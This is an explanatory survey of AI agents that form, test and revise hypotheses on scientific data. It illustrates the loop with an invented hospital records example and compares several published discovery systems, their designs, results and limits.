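# AI agents that form hypotheses, query data and revise their explanations: how they find what nobody asked for, and how to check it

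## What is a hypothesis, query and revision loop, and how does it differ from a fixed pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that can run code or other tools, see the output and decide what to do next. Researchers in biology, physics, economics and other fields now give such agents data to analyse, with or without a specific question. The agent works in a loop. It writes down a hypothesis, runs an analysis to test it, and uses the result to choose what to ask next. In a fixed pipeline, the older alternative, a person decides every question and every step before seeing the data. A loop can reach findings that nobody asked for, but it can also reach false ones by routes that are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

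### The four steps

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent states a hypothesis, a claim about the data that could turn out false. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, define it as a sentence that relates some variables to each other in some context, for example "among patients over 65, weekend admission goes with a longer stay".
2. The agent runs a query. A query is any operation that asks something of the data, from looking up a single row to fitting a statistical model.
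3. The agent interprets the output: does it support the hypothesis, count against it, or leave the matter open?
4. The agent revises. It keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis, and picks the next query accordingly.

In a hypothesis, query and revision loop, earlier answers can change later questions. A program that runs the same test on a hundred columns is a fixed pipeline, because its hundredth question would be the same whatever the first ninety-nine answers were. A fixed pipeline can also use a language model at every stage. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, calls such systems "workflows" because a programmer sets in advance the path along which language models and tools run. It distinguishes them from "agents", where the model directs its own steps.

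### A hospital with too many short stays

The hospital in this example and all its numbers are invented. Its table covers 20,000 stays, 1,000 a month for twenty months. Each row gives the patient's age and sex, the ward, the diagnosis, the treatments, the times of admission and discharge, the length of stay, and whether the patient died or came back within thirty days.

The table first goes through a fixed pipeline that runs twelve comparisons. An analyst has chosen three outcomes (length of stay, death, return within thirty days) and four ways to split the patients (sex, age over or under 65, emergency or planned admission, weekday or weekend admission). A few seconds later the analyst has all twelve results, which show, for example, that emergency patients stay longer and that older patients return more often.

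Then the hospital gives the same table to an agent, with no question at all.

| Round | Hypothesis | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Plot all lengths of stay | 340 stays under three hours form an odd cluster of their own |
| 2 | Short stays are a steady trickle | Count them by month | 4 a month for fourteen months, then about 47 a month from March |
| 3 | A new infusion, in use since March, lets patients go home early | Count infusion patients among the short stays since March | 17 of 284, or 6%; among all stays since March, also 6% |
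| 4 | The short stays share something else | Compare them with other stays on every remaining column | 260 of the 284 end at exactly 00:00 |
| 5 | Since March, midnight discharges carry the wrong date | Add a day to those discharges and count again | 24 short stays remain, 4 a month, as before March |

The infusion did not explain the short stays, although it arrived in the right month and could plausibly shorten a stay. If it had been the cause, infusion patients would have made up far more of the short stays than their usual share, but their share was exactly the same as usual.

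The real cause was clerical. Until February the hospital's software wrote the midnight at the end of Tuesday as "Tuesday 24:00". After an update it wrote "Tuesday 00:00", which is the midnight at the start of Tuesday. A patient who came in at ten on Monday evening and left at the end of Tuesday, after 26 hours, now appears to have left after two. (Anyone admitted and discharged on the same Tuesday gets a negative length, and the software drops the row.)

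The twelve comparisons did not cover when the short stays began, whether these patients shared a treatment, or at what minute they left, and the pipeline had no way to add these questions in response to its results. An analyst could write a thirteenth comparison, short stays by hour of discharge, but would have little reason to think of it before seeing round 4, which the agent reached only because round 3 had failed. Four of the twelve comparisons also used the damaged length-of-stay column, and the pipeline had no step that would detect the damage.

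Even round 5 leaves something to do. The table holds no list of software updates, so somebody still has to phone the records office.

### Fixing the code, fixing the test, changing the hypothesis

Developers often describe agents as correcting themselves. That can mean three different things, and only one of them closes the loop.

Suppose the agent's script in round 2 crashes because the dates are stored as text, and the agent rewrites the script so that it runs. This is code repair, and it provides no information about the hospital.

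Suppose next that the agent had opened round 3 by plotting monthly infusions beside monthly short stays. Both jump in March, so the plot fits the infusion hypothesis, but it would also fit any other cause that began in March. Counting how many of the short stays were infusion patients is a much better test. Switching to it would revise the test and leave the hypothesis unchanged.

Giving up on the infusion and turning to the clock revises the hypothesis. This makes the process a loop in the full sense, because a result has changed the explanation.

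In the AutoDiscovery system, Agarwal and colleagues set separate limits on writing code and redesigning experiments. The component that writes code gets six attempts. If a reviewing component then finds that the experiment failed to test the hypothesis, a "reviser" may redesign the experiment once, but it is instructed to keep testing the same hypothesis. The reviser therefore never changes the hypothesis, which changes when the system proposes its next one with earlier results in view.

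An agent can be good at repair but poor at revision. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) describes an agent that works out the laws of simulated physical systems. One of its common failures was to commit early to a family of models and not reconsider when the fit was poor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists the ability to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" among the requirements for more autonomous systems. This is hard because, after round 3 for example, an agent committed to the infusion explanation could always blame the test (perhaps three hours was the wrong cut-off, or perhaps some infusions were recorded under another code) and keep changing it until one version supported that explanation.

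### Who chooses the question

Agarwal and colleagues call an agent goal-driven if it receives a research question along with the data, and open-ended if it receives only the data and chooses its own questions. They note that most work up to 2025 was goal-driven. The physics agent is also goal-driven, because it was given the task of finding a system's equation of motion and could choose only how to find it.

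The difference affects when to stop. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* that a goal-driven search has a natural end, because finding the target again does little more than confirm the first result. Open-ended exploration has no such end, so it usually stops when a budget runs out. Somebody must then decide which results deserve attention without a question to judge them against.

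In practice this is a matter of degree. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3 a system chooses and runs experiments to answer a question that people have set, at level 4 it forms subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and at level 5 it identifies important problems by itself. An open-ended agent given a hospital table is probably nearest level 4 in its choice of questions, since a person still decided that the table and its columns were worth examining.

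### P-values, false positives and two kinds of analysis

Both pipelines and loops rely on statistical tests. A test usually produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

In round 3, the agent counted 17 infusion patients among 284 short stays, which is about what chance alone would produce, since 6% of all patients received the infusion. If it had counted 25, the p-value would have been about 0.03, because a count of 25 or more would turn up roughly three times in a hundred even if the infusion had nothing to do with short stays. The calculation assumes no effect and doesn't account for how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.03 would not have made the infusion hypothesis 97% likely to be true.

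Many fields count a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Under that rule, about one in twenty tests for effects that don't exist will appear to find one, which is called a false positive.

Exploratory analysis searches data for hypotheses worth testing. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis on data that played no part in suggesting it, with both the hypothesis and the test fixed beforehand. Rounds 1 to 4 are exploratory. Round 5 mixes the two, because the agent made a definite prediction that held, but tested it on the same rows that had suggested the midnight hypothesis. For a proper confirmation, the hospital could wait for September's stays, which did not exist when the agent did its work, and check whether those with midnight discharges come out a day short.

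A p-value has its textbook meaning only in confirmatory work, and an open-ended loop is mostly exploratory. Liu and colleagues, for example, say the purpose of what they call hypothesis hunting is to "surface promising findings", which makes the loop's output a list of leads for people to investigate and validate by experiment.

### Before language models

The idea of a machine that searches for hypotheses is about sixty years old. DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which show the masses of a molecule's fragments. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn new rules for reading the spectra.

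Bacon, a program that *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates to 1978, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It changed one variable at a time and searched for a combination of variables that stayed constant. It rediscovered the ideal gas law by finding that, for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant. Langley, who wrote Bacon, reviews this line of research in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024).

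DENDRAL and Bacon did little revising in the sense of round 4, but Kekada, a program from around 1990, did more. It had separate components for proposing hypotheses, setting expectations about an experiment's outcome, modifying hypotheses and adjusting its confidence in them. When something unexpected happened, it designed experiments to explain the anomaly. Using simulated experiments, it followed the biochemist Hans Krebs's path to the urea cycle, the process by which the body disposes of excess nitrogen. Langley writes that most discovery programs instead processed their data in one batch and built each model from scratch, and that work on revising models as new observations came in was rare.

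The robot scientist Adam ran this loop in a real laboratory, and King's team published the results in 2009 in *The Automation of Science*. Adam looked for the genes responsible for "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which are enzymes that biologists believed yeast makes but could not match to genes. It proposed candidate genes, chose growth experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with robot arms and incubators, and updated its hypotheses. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed at a p-value below 0.05; if all 20 had been false, about one would be expected to pass. For one enzyme, the team then purified the proteins and tested them by hand, and the results supported all three of Adam's candidate genes. Six of the 20 hypotheses were already in the literature but missing from Adam's database, so they served as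 an unplanned check on the method.

Adam revised its hypotheses in light of results, but it could propose only that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. Before the first experiment, the team had to write out yeast metabolism as a logical model with roughly 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists the model, the assays, the search space and the hardware as things people had engineered in advance.

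Pattern-mining tools look for the unexpected by scoring every pattern of a given form, rather than forming hypotheses one by one. In the 1990s, association-rule programs searched supermarket receipts for sets of products that often sell together. In 2011, David Reshef and colleagues introduced the maximal information coefficient, a score for how strongly two variables are related, whatever the shape of the relationship. *Density distribution of gene expression profiles* gives the coefficient's purpose as exploring possible, undiscovered relationships. Albanese, Riccadonna and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis*, added a way to test such scores against scores from shuffled data.

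*Detecting Trivariate Associations in High-Dimensional Datasets* scores all 171 possible pairs of 19 health and economic variables and finds seven strong associations. One is between infant deaths and deaths under the age of five, and another is between thinness at ages five to nine and thinness at ages one to nineteen. Both associations are real but close to true by definition, and the method cannot filter them out on that basis because it doesn't use the meaning of the columns.

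Such a tool might well have flagged the hospital's midnight discharges if someone had given it discharge hour as a column. But it would only have listed them with every other association in the table. Although it searches broadly, it is still a fixed pipeline, because none of its steps uses a result to form a different kind of question.

### What language models added

Language models brought general background knowledge and made it possible to state a hypothesis in ordinary words. King writes, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." Adam's logic could not express the idea that a clerk's software had started writing midnight differently. A language model can state that hypothesis, and it was trained on enough text about hospitals, infusions and 24-hour clocks to come up with it. It can then write whatever code is needed to test it.

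SciExplorer, a physics agent built by Nägele and Marquardt, ran mainly on the 2025 model GPT-5 Pro. It chose starting conditions for a simulated system, watched the motion, wrote its own analysis code and ended by stating an equation. It had no instructions specific to mechanics, yet for many of the systems its equation matched the true one almost perfectly. It did worst on systems unlike any familiar model, such as a particle in an arbitrary force field, which suggests that it relied a good deal on physics it already knew.

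Memory alone was not enough, though, because a language model without tools could not recover the equation when the researchers also gave it plots from the same number of experiments, with randomly chosen starting conditions. This comparison removed both the tools and the ability to choose experiments, so it cannot show which mattered more.

Free text also allows a kind of mistake that Adam's rigid logic ruled out. Agarwal and colleagues report that language models occasionally introduce attributes that the dataset does not contain, even when instructed not to.

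By the end of 2026, the loop had become the standard description of the field. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey systems that link reading, hypotheses, experiments and analysis through repeated feedback. How well the feedback works is less settled. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) accept that laboratories have confirmed several findings by such systems, but call the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "often anecdotal" in biomedicine.

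### What a fixed pipeline does better

The first advantage of a fixed pipeline is a known error rate. Suppose none of the hospital's twelve comparisons reflects a real difference. With a threshold of 0.05 and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The analyst can calculate this in advance and correct for it. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/12, about 0.004, for each comparison keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. With a loop, nobody knows beforehand how many tests will run or which ones, because that depends partly on the data.

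A pipeline also gives the same twelve numbers every time the same code runs on the same table, while an agent's results vary from run to run. Nägele and Marquardt made five attempts at each mechanical system, and for all but two systems at least one of the five found the correct model. That is a strong result for five attempts, but a single attempt may miss a model that one of five would find.

An agent's loop can also take much longer than a fixed pipeline. In experiments with models from 2024 and early 2025, Agarwal and colleagues found that their agents needed 75 seconds on average for each hypothesis, so testing 500 one after another would take about ten hours. They also wrote a conventional program that enumerated up to a million subsets of the data and ran preset analyses on them in under ten minutes. Many of its results were shallow or repeated the same finding for slightly different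 groups of patients or schools, so the researchers suggest using such a program for a quick first pass and saving the agents for more complex hypotheses. Anthropic likewise tells developers to start with the simplest design that works, and warns that an agent's independence brings higher costs and errors that can compound.

The hospital can use both the loop and the fixed pipeline. Once the agent has found the midnight error, the hospital can add short stays by hour of discharge to its pipeline as a thirteenth comparison and run it every month at almost no cost.

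## How do working systems run the loop?

The hospital agent needed five rounds. Real systems may run hundreds of analyses, whose code and output soon exceed what a language model can process at once. Their designers therefore have to choose which earlier results to give the model when it generates the next question. They also decide how many analyses run in parallel, what makes the system revise an explanation, and when the run ends.

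### AutoDiscovery works through one hypothesis at a time

Agarwal and colleagues split each turn of AutoDiscovery's loop among several roles. Language models with their own written instructions fill most of the roles, and a fixed rule determines which role acts next.

1. An experiment generator describes an analysis in words. It may use only the columns in the dataset, or columns it can derive from them, and it must not repeat an earlier plan.
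2. A hypothesis generator predicts what the analysis will show, and this prediction is the hypothesis. The test therefore comes before the claim, whereas the hospital agent started from the claim.
3. A programmer writes the code, and an ordinary program runs it. If the code draws a chart, another language model describes the chart in words.
4. An analyst reads the output. If the code crashed or ran out of time, the analyst sends it back with advice, up to the limit of six attempts.
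5. A reviewer checks whether the code followed the plan and whether the result bears on the hypothesis. If not, a reviser redesigns the experiment, once only, and steps 3 to 5 run again.

Even a simple code repair can affect the result. In one logged failure, a program analysing body mass data refitted its model 100 times to measure how uncertain its estimates were, and ran out of time. The analyst suggested fewer refits and a smaller sample, which would let the code finish but make the estimates rougher.

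In the hospital example, the plan might compare the share of infusion patients among short stays with their share among all stays. The hypothesis generator predicts that the first share is higher, and the code returns 6% for both. The reviewer accepts the test because it gave a clear answer, and the hypothesis counts as unsupported. The explanation can change only in the experiment generator's next plan.

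Even then, the generator doesn't have to follow up. Its instructions encourage experiments not directly related to the last one, so it could turn to weekend admissions and leave the short stays unexplained. This suits a system meant to collect many separate findings better than one meant to explain a single puzzle.

The hypotheses form a tree, with each new one branching off an earlier one. When the generator writes a plan, it receives every experiment and result on the path back to the start of the tree, but nothing from other branches. If one branch uncovered the midnight error, the others would keep using the damaged length-of-stay column. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a path of more than about 150 experiments can exceed the amount of text the model can read at once and make its behaviour erratic.

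AutoDiscovery chooses which branch to extend largely by Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far each result moved the model's beliefs. The first version tested hypotheses one at a time. A version from February 2026 tests five at once and got through 500 in about eight hours, the time that 100 had taken before. It also begins with eight hypotheses branching from the root of the tree, so that one striking early result doesn't determine the direction of the whole search. Researchers can add their own starting experiments.

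### Kosmos pools its results in a world model

The company Edison Scientific designed Kosmos for much larger investigations (Mitchener, Yiu et al., *Kosmos*, 2025). A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, such as finding out why some brain cells are more vulnerable to ageing than others. Kosmos is therefore goal-driven, but its objectives are broad enough to leave most of the detailed questions open.

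Kosmos works in cycles:

1. A language model consults the world model, a structured record of what the system has found so far, and proposes up to ten tasks.
2. Each task goes to a separate agent. Data-analysis agents write and run code, while literature agents search for papers and read them.
3. Summaries of the results go into the world model.
4. The language model proposes the next tasks from the updated record or, if it judges the objective complete, Kosmos writes its reports.

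(Elsewhere in AI research, "world model" usually means a model that predicts how an environment will behave. In Kosmos it is closer to a shared laboratory notebook.)

In the company's launch announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain why the system needs such a record. Their earlier system could take only so many steps before it reached the limit on how much text its language model could handle. With the world model, the system can plan new tasks from summaries instead of rereading all the code and papers. But summaries leave things out. If an agent in the hospital reported only that short stays rose in March, the later cycles would have no record of the discharge times unless an agent checked them again in a new task.

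A run lasts up to 12 hours, and most of the published tests went up to 20 cycles. On average, a run includes 166 data-analysis tasks, which produce 42,000 lines of code (roughly 250 per task), and 36 literature tasks, which cover 1,500 papers (roughly 40 per task). Over 20 cycles, that would be about ten tasks per cycle.

Data analysis and literature search can build on each other. In a run on the brain chemistry of cooled mice, an analysis singled out one group of molecules, a literature search found a known energy-saving process involving them, and another analysis tested a competing explanation.

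At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. It links every statement and figure to its source, either a paper or a Jupyter notebook (a document that keeps code, output and charts together). Rodriques and Hinks say users can trace a conclusion to the specific lines of code or passage behind it. A hospital manager who doubted that short stays had risen from 4 a month to 47 could open the notebook and check whether the code defined "short" as under three hours or under six.

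The links show where a statement came from, but not whether it is right. Each report contains about 25 claims, so a run leaves 75 to 100 to check, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to check them. Each report also draws on only eight or nine tasks, so the links in a run with four reports lead to at most 36 of the roughly 200 tasks. A reader who followed every link might not learn what the system tried in the rest.

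A scientist also cannot step in while Kosmos is running. Its research directions depend on how the objective is worded, and separate runs on the same objective may reach different findings. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run it several times to sample the directions it might take.

### LLM-AutoSciLab looks for the experiment that separates rival explanations

AutoDiscovery and Kosmos analyse existing data. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that can request new measurements, though so far only from simulated experiments. The loop tries to recover a hidden law, such as the equation for the speed of a chemical reaction, from a limited number of measurements.

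The system begins each round by collecting rival hypotheses. It samples equations from a small language model in batches of five, discards those that don't run or make no sense on the data, and groups the rest by form, ignoring the values of constants. Sampling stops when another batch barely changes the mix of forms, or after 20 hypotheses. A larger model then names a leading hypothesis and some alternatives, and suggests ranges of conditions in which an experiment might distinguish them.

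The choice of experiment within those ranges follows a formula. For a possible experiment x, each hypothesis predicts a result, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on up to f_K(x). The disagreement score is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the logarithms of these predictions:

D(x) = SD[log₁₀ f₁(x), log₁₀ f₂(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)]

The score uses logarithms, so it depends on the ratio between predictions. Predictions of 1 and 10 get the same score as predictions of 100 and 1,000. The system favours the experiments with the highest scores but keeps some variety among them.

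Suppose two hypotheses predict how fast an enzyme converts a substance, where s is the amount of the substance. Under the first, the reaction speeds up as s increases and then levels off, with rate = 10s/(5 + s). Under the second, too much of the substance slows the reaction down again, with rate = 10s/(5 + s + s²/100). The numbers are invented, but both types of law appear in the benchmark that Kabra and colleagues built.

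| Amount of substance | Rate if it levels off | Rate if it falls again | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.52 |

A measurement at 1 would fit both hypotheses, however precise it was. A measurement at 1,000 would rule one of them out.

The same reasoning applies to existing data. In the hospital, counting the infusion patients was a better test than plotting the monthly totals, because only the count distinguished the infusion hypothesis from the others.

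After each set of measurements, the system refits its equations and updates a record of which hypotheses have survived, which have failed and which remain uncertain. It also refits the leading equation to random resamples of the data and converts the stability of the predictions into a confidence score between 0 and 1. While the score is below 0.9, the system looks for experiments that distinguish between the competing hypotheses; above that, it switches to experiments that refine the leading equation. Because the score measures stability, a wrong equation could also score above 0.9 if all the data came from a range where it happened to fit.

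Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks. One set, NewtonBench, contains altered versions of physical laws, which a model can't recall from a textbook. The researchers built the other two sets, which cover enzyme reactions and networks of genes that switch each other on or off. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method found the right form of equation or, for the genes, the complete network.

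| Tasks | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best competing method | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws (NewtonBench) | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

The physics results show that an equation can fit the data well and still be the wrong explanation. PySR, a program that searches for equations to fit a fixed dataset, matched the numbers closely in 74.5% of tasks but found the right form of law in only 24.1%. For an oscillating system, for example, it added a sine term that did not belong.

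The enzyme results are less convincing. The closest competitor also chose experiments on which its hypotheses disagreed, but took those hypotheses from a fixed list written by people. It did better on the easy tasks, scoring 77.8% against LLM-AutoSciLab's 55.6%. LLM-AutoSciLab owes its overall lead to the hard tasks, where it scored 42.9% and the competitor scored 0%. However, the published percentages fit 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab, 21 of them hard, and only 38 for the competitor, three of them hard. On the easy and medium tasks together, they imply 11 successes out of 36 for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 out of 35 for the competitor. Letting a language model invent hypotheses may well help when the true law isn't on anyone's list, but the competitor's three hard tasks are too few to show it.

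The researchers got better evidence for the selection rule by removing only that rule from the system. Performance dropped substantially on all three sets of tasks.

The main results also benefit from conditions that a laboratory wouldn't offer. The simulated measurements contained no noise, and when the researchers added a moderate amount, the system recovered far fewer complete gene networks. More seriously, the system's record can include a score that compares the current equation with the true law, and the final selection keeps an earlier equation if its score was clearly better. A real scientist couldn't calculate this score without already knowing the law.

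### A network of reviewers and a written contract

Liu and colleagues model their system, ASCollab, on a scientific community. Sixteen agents study the same cancer data for 40 rounds. Each has its own expertise and a fixed research style, such as a preference for exploring new ground or for working alone. Each round, an agent chooses a question, takes up to 40 steps of reasoning, searching or coding, and writes a report. It can invite other agents to comment on the work.

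Two other agents then review each report without knowing which agent wrote it. They can read the code but can't run it. Another language model compares related reports in small groups, and the best half of the round's reports enter an archive that all the agents can search. Over 40 rounds, the agents write 640 reports, and about 320 enter the archive. Because the share is fixed, half of a round's reports get in even if all of them are wrong.

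Sakana AI's system separates planning from testing. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machine-learning research, where each project has a program to improve and a score to measure the improvement. Several workers run in parallel, each with its own sequence of cycles. In every cycle, an ideation agent reads the earlier results and writes a "contract" containing a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks. The ideation agent can't run experiments or change code. An execution agent then carries out the plan within a fixed number of evaluations.

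The contract records the hypothesis before the first result comes in, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answer. A contract is complete when an attempt passes all its checks. A separate rule makes a new program the worker's best if it runs correctly and scores higher than the last one, so a program can become the best without having properly tested the hypothesis that led to it.

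One 40-cycle project looked for a better way to give a language model facts from long documents that another program had processed in pieces. Redesigning that program or its training never raised accuracy above 51.7%. Using the user's question to choose which piece to draw on raised it to 90.8%, and two further changes brought it to 98.0%. The system's own paper attributes the difficulty to choosing the right piece, a different explanation from those that led to the redesigns. Lange and colleagues note that this result comes from an artificial retrieval task and may not carry over to other tasks.

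### What the designs remember, run in parallel, revise and stop for

| System | What the next step can see | What runs in parallel | What prompts a revision | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | Earlier experiments on the same branch | Five hypotheses, in the 2026 version | An uninformative test leads to one redesign; a new hypothesis follows in any case | A budget of hypotheses |
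| Kosmos | Summaries in the world model | Up to ten tasks | A language model's reading of the world model | A language model judges the objective complete |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | All measurements and a record of surviving and failed hypotheses | The sampling of hypotheses | New measurements and unstable refits | A budget of experiments |
| ASCollab | The shared archive and the agent's own past work | Sixteen agents | The agent's own reading of earlier work | A set number of rounds |
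| The Agentic Scientist | The worker's history and conclusions from other workers | Several workers | Failed checks, scores and other workers' conclusions | A set number of cycles |

Liu and colleagues tested the value of shared memory by running the same agents without the archive or the list of colleagues. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, while the network's top 25 contained no duplicates. An expert who rated 25 findings from each group also judged the network's more novel and of higher quality. The test can't separate the benefit of reading other agents' work from the benefit of collaborating, because the isolated agents could do neither.

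Memory can also hinder a search. The Agentic Scientist can archive its workers' histories at regular intervals and restart them with only the best program so far, because old material might bias new ideas. In the hospital, a reset like this could help an agent look beyond the infusion hypothesis, but without a record that the hypothesis had failed, the agent could end up testing it again.

People need to be able to read the record too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps its memory as a report in ordinary language, so a scientist can follow the research and question it. Separate "audit agents" can answer questions about a run from its code, logs and saved states. The scientist can choose the hypotheses or leave that to the system. Kosmos did not offer this choice at its launch.

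Running tasks in parallel saves time but leaves fewer points at which results can change the next questions. Agents can adjust within their own tasks, but the 202 tasks in an average Kosmos run can influence each other only between cycles, or about 20 times. AutoDiscovery can change direction up to 499 times if it tests its 500 hypotheses one at a time, but only about 100 times if it tests them in batches of five. Agarwal and colleagues found that batching did not reduce the number of surprising findings, perhaps because their system looks for many separate results. Batching would probably do more harm in a puzzle like the short stays, where each round depended on the one before. Ten agents working at once could have tested ten explanations for the jump in March, but none could have built on another's failed explanation.

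The systems also differ in how precisely they define a reason to revise. LLM-AutoSciLab uses a calculation to decide whether to keep testing rival explanations or move on, so an outsider can check its choice. In Kosmos, a language model reads the accumulated summaries and decides what to do next. The model can consider evidence that a formula wasn't designed to handle, such as a paper that explains an odd result, but it is harder to tell whether it gave a failed test its proper weight.

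Longer runs do not always produce better explanations. Mitchener and colleagues asked academic groups how long they would have needed to reach Kosmos's findings themselves. The estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. Rodriques and Hinks suspect that the value of a run would eventually fall, because Kosmos is more likely to chase spurious correlations in longer runs. In one 35-cycle run, the researchers found the discoveries in the report written after cycle 8 more coherent than those reported at the end. They wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, then had Kosmos write a final version from these and the results of all 35 cycles.

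None of the five systems stops because a finding has met a fixed standard of evidence. LLM-AutoSciLab has a confidence threshold, but crossing it only changes which experiments come next. Kosmos can stop early if a language model judges that the objective is complete. AutoDiscovery runs until it has tested every hypothesis in its budget, even if the table holds nothing worth finding after the first ten.

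## Why does a loop turn up findings nobody asked for?

The hospital's agent investigated midnight, though the hospital had never asked about it, because a plot showed an odd cluster, a monthly count jumped, a plausible explanation failed, and the model could draw on knowledge of how clocks show the end of a day. Running the queries also took so little effort that nobody had to decide beforehand whether the lead was worth following. Researchers have tested most of these causes separately and found that agents are better at some parts of the process than others. AutoDiscovery adds another cause, because its search rewards results that shift the model's beliefs.

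### Each result opens new questions

The hospital's question about midnight arose only in round 4, and the number of possible questions grows quickly with each round. Suppose an agent has time for five queries, and each result can support the hypothesis, count against it or leave the matter open. If each outcome leads to a different next question, there is one possible first question, then 3 possible second questions, 9 third, 27 fourth and 81 fifth, for a total of 121. The agent runs only five queries, and the results determine which five. A fixed pipeline would need all 121 questions on its list to be sure of including those five, and with ten rounds it would need 29,524.

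Real trees contain fewer distinct questions than this, because different routes often lead to the same question and a model may propose the same follow-up whatever the result. A long enough fixed list of questions can also produce surprises. The conventional program that Agarwal and colleagues wrote for comparison yielded an average of 109 distinct results that surprised the language model. But the researchers had written the forms of all its questions in advance, such as a correlation within a subgroup, and "Is the software writing the wrong date?" doesn't fit those forms.

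SciExplorer's work on simulated waves shows how an agent in a loop can change its plan after seeing a result. Nägele and Marquardt report that the agent usually started by releasing a single bell-shaped pulse. If the pulse travelled like a wave, the agent sent in low-amplitude waves of different wavelengths to see how frequency depended on wavelength, then raised the amplitude to see whether the behaviour changed. If the pulse settled into a steady state, the agent changed its plan. Running several experiments mattered more for some systems than for others, and was especially important for finding the law of a particle pulled towards an off-centre point, where a single trajectory gave the agent too little information.

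### Failed expectations, when the agent follows them up

A pipeline that counts short stays by month prints 47 for March and continues to April. The hospital agent had expected about 4, so it had to explain the 47.

Agents often fail to follow up on unexpected things they come across, though doing so is perhaps the most natural explanation of how a loop finds what nobody asked for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) studied what happened when agents came across complete solutions to their own tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

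A ready-made answer isn't quite the same as an anomaly in a dataset, and some agents may have left it alone because using it looked like cheating. Still, the result fits a pattern Engländer describes, in which agents use their environment to fetch information they expect but seldom to revise their strategy. The choice of tools, the amount of computation and the training data all made a difference, but even with the best combination, agents ignored the solution in most trials.

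In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is how people build these agents. Two agents might investigate a new material in different ways. The first generates a varied set of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. The second predicts how each possible experiment would turn out under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one and carries the updated hypotheses forward. Data can contradict an agent only if it has committed to a prediction. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious. LLM-AutoSciLab's disagreement score comes close to the second approach.

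### Noticing what no test was set to detect

The hospital agent's first query plotted the lengths of stay without a hypothesis, and the plot showed an unexpected cluster at one end of the distribution.

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether having a hypothesis makes people miss findings they weren't asked for. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Some students received three hypotheses to test and were invited to report anything else they could conclude. Others were asked only what they concluded from the data. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a waving gorilla. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high among students without hypotheses (p = 0.034), apparently because the three hypotheses could be tested without drawing a plot. The comparison included only 33 students, so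 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

One reply to the experiment, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objects that an irrelevant gorilla represents that relationship poorly, since spotting one is not much like having a scientific insight. A further reply, *Data bias*, argues that data have no surprising or important qualities without some hypothesis or theory, and that a falling apple became interesting only when somebody had a question about it. This is also true of the hospital data, where a two-hour stay is odd only to someone who knows roughly how long people stay in hospital. But an agent can have that general expectation without having a specific hypothesis about infusions.

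Early agents failed to recognise the gorilla in the data. *Your AI can’t see gorillas* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given the data with no hypotheses. Both drew the scatter plot, then reported averages and trends. When the author sent them the plot as an image and told them to look at it, both noted a strange pattern, but neither identified it as a gorilla.

Newer models catch more obvious oddities but still miss subtle ones. In July 2026, Posit (2026), which makes data-science software, published a test in which an agent works through an ordinary analysis and then draws a plot containing a realistic flaw, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns or missing values filled in along a straight line. The agent gets full marks for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half marks if it does so only when asked what it sees. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini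 3.5 Flash, scored 16%.

Models usually reported the flaws when they were slightly more obvious, so Posit attributes the misses to difficulty seeing the flaws in plots rather than reluctance to report them. This is a real improvement on an earlier Posit test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 looked at a plot where larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones and reported "a strong positive relationship". The hospital's 340 short stays would probably be visible enough in a plot for a current model to detect, and it could read the 260 discharges at 00:00 from a table without needing a plot.

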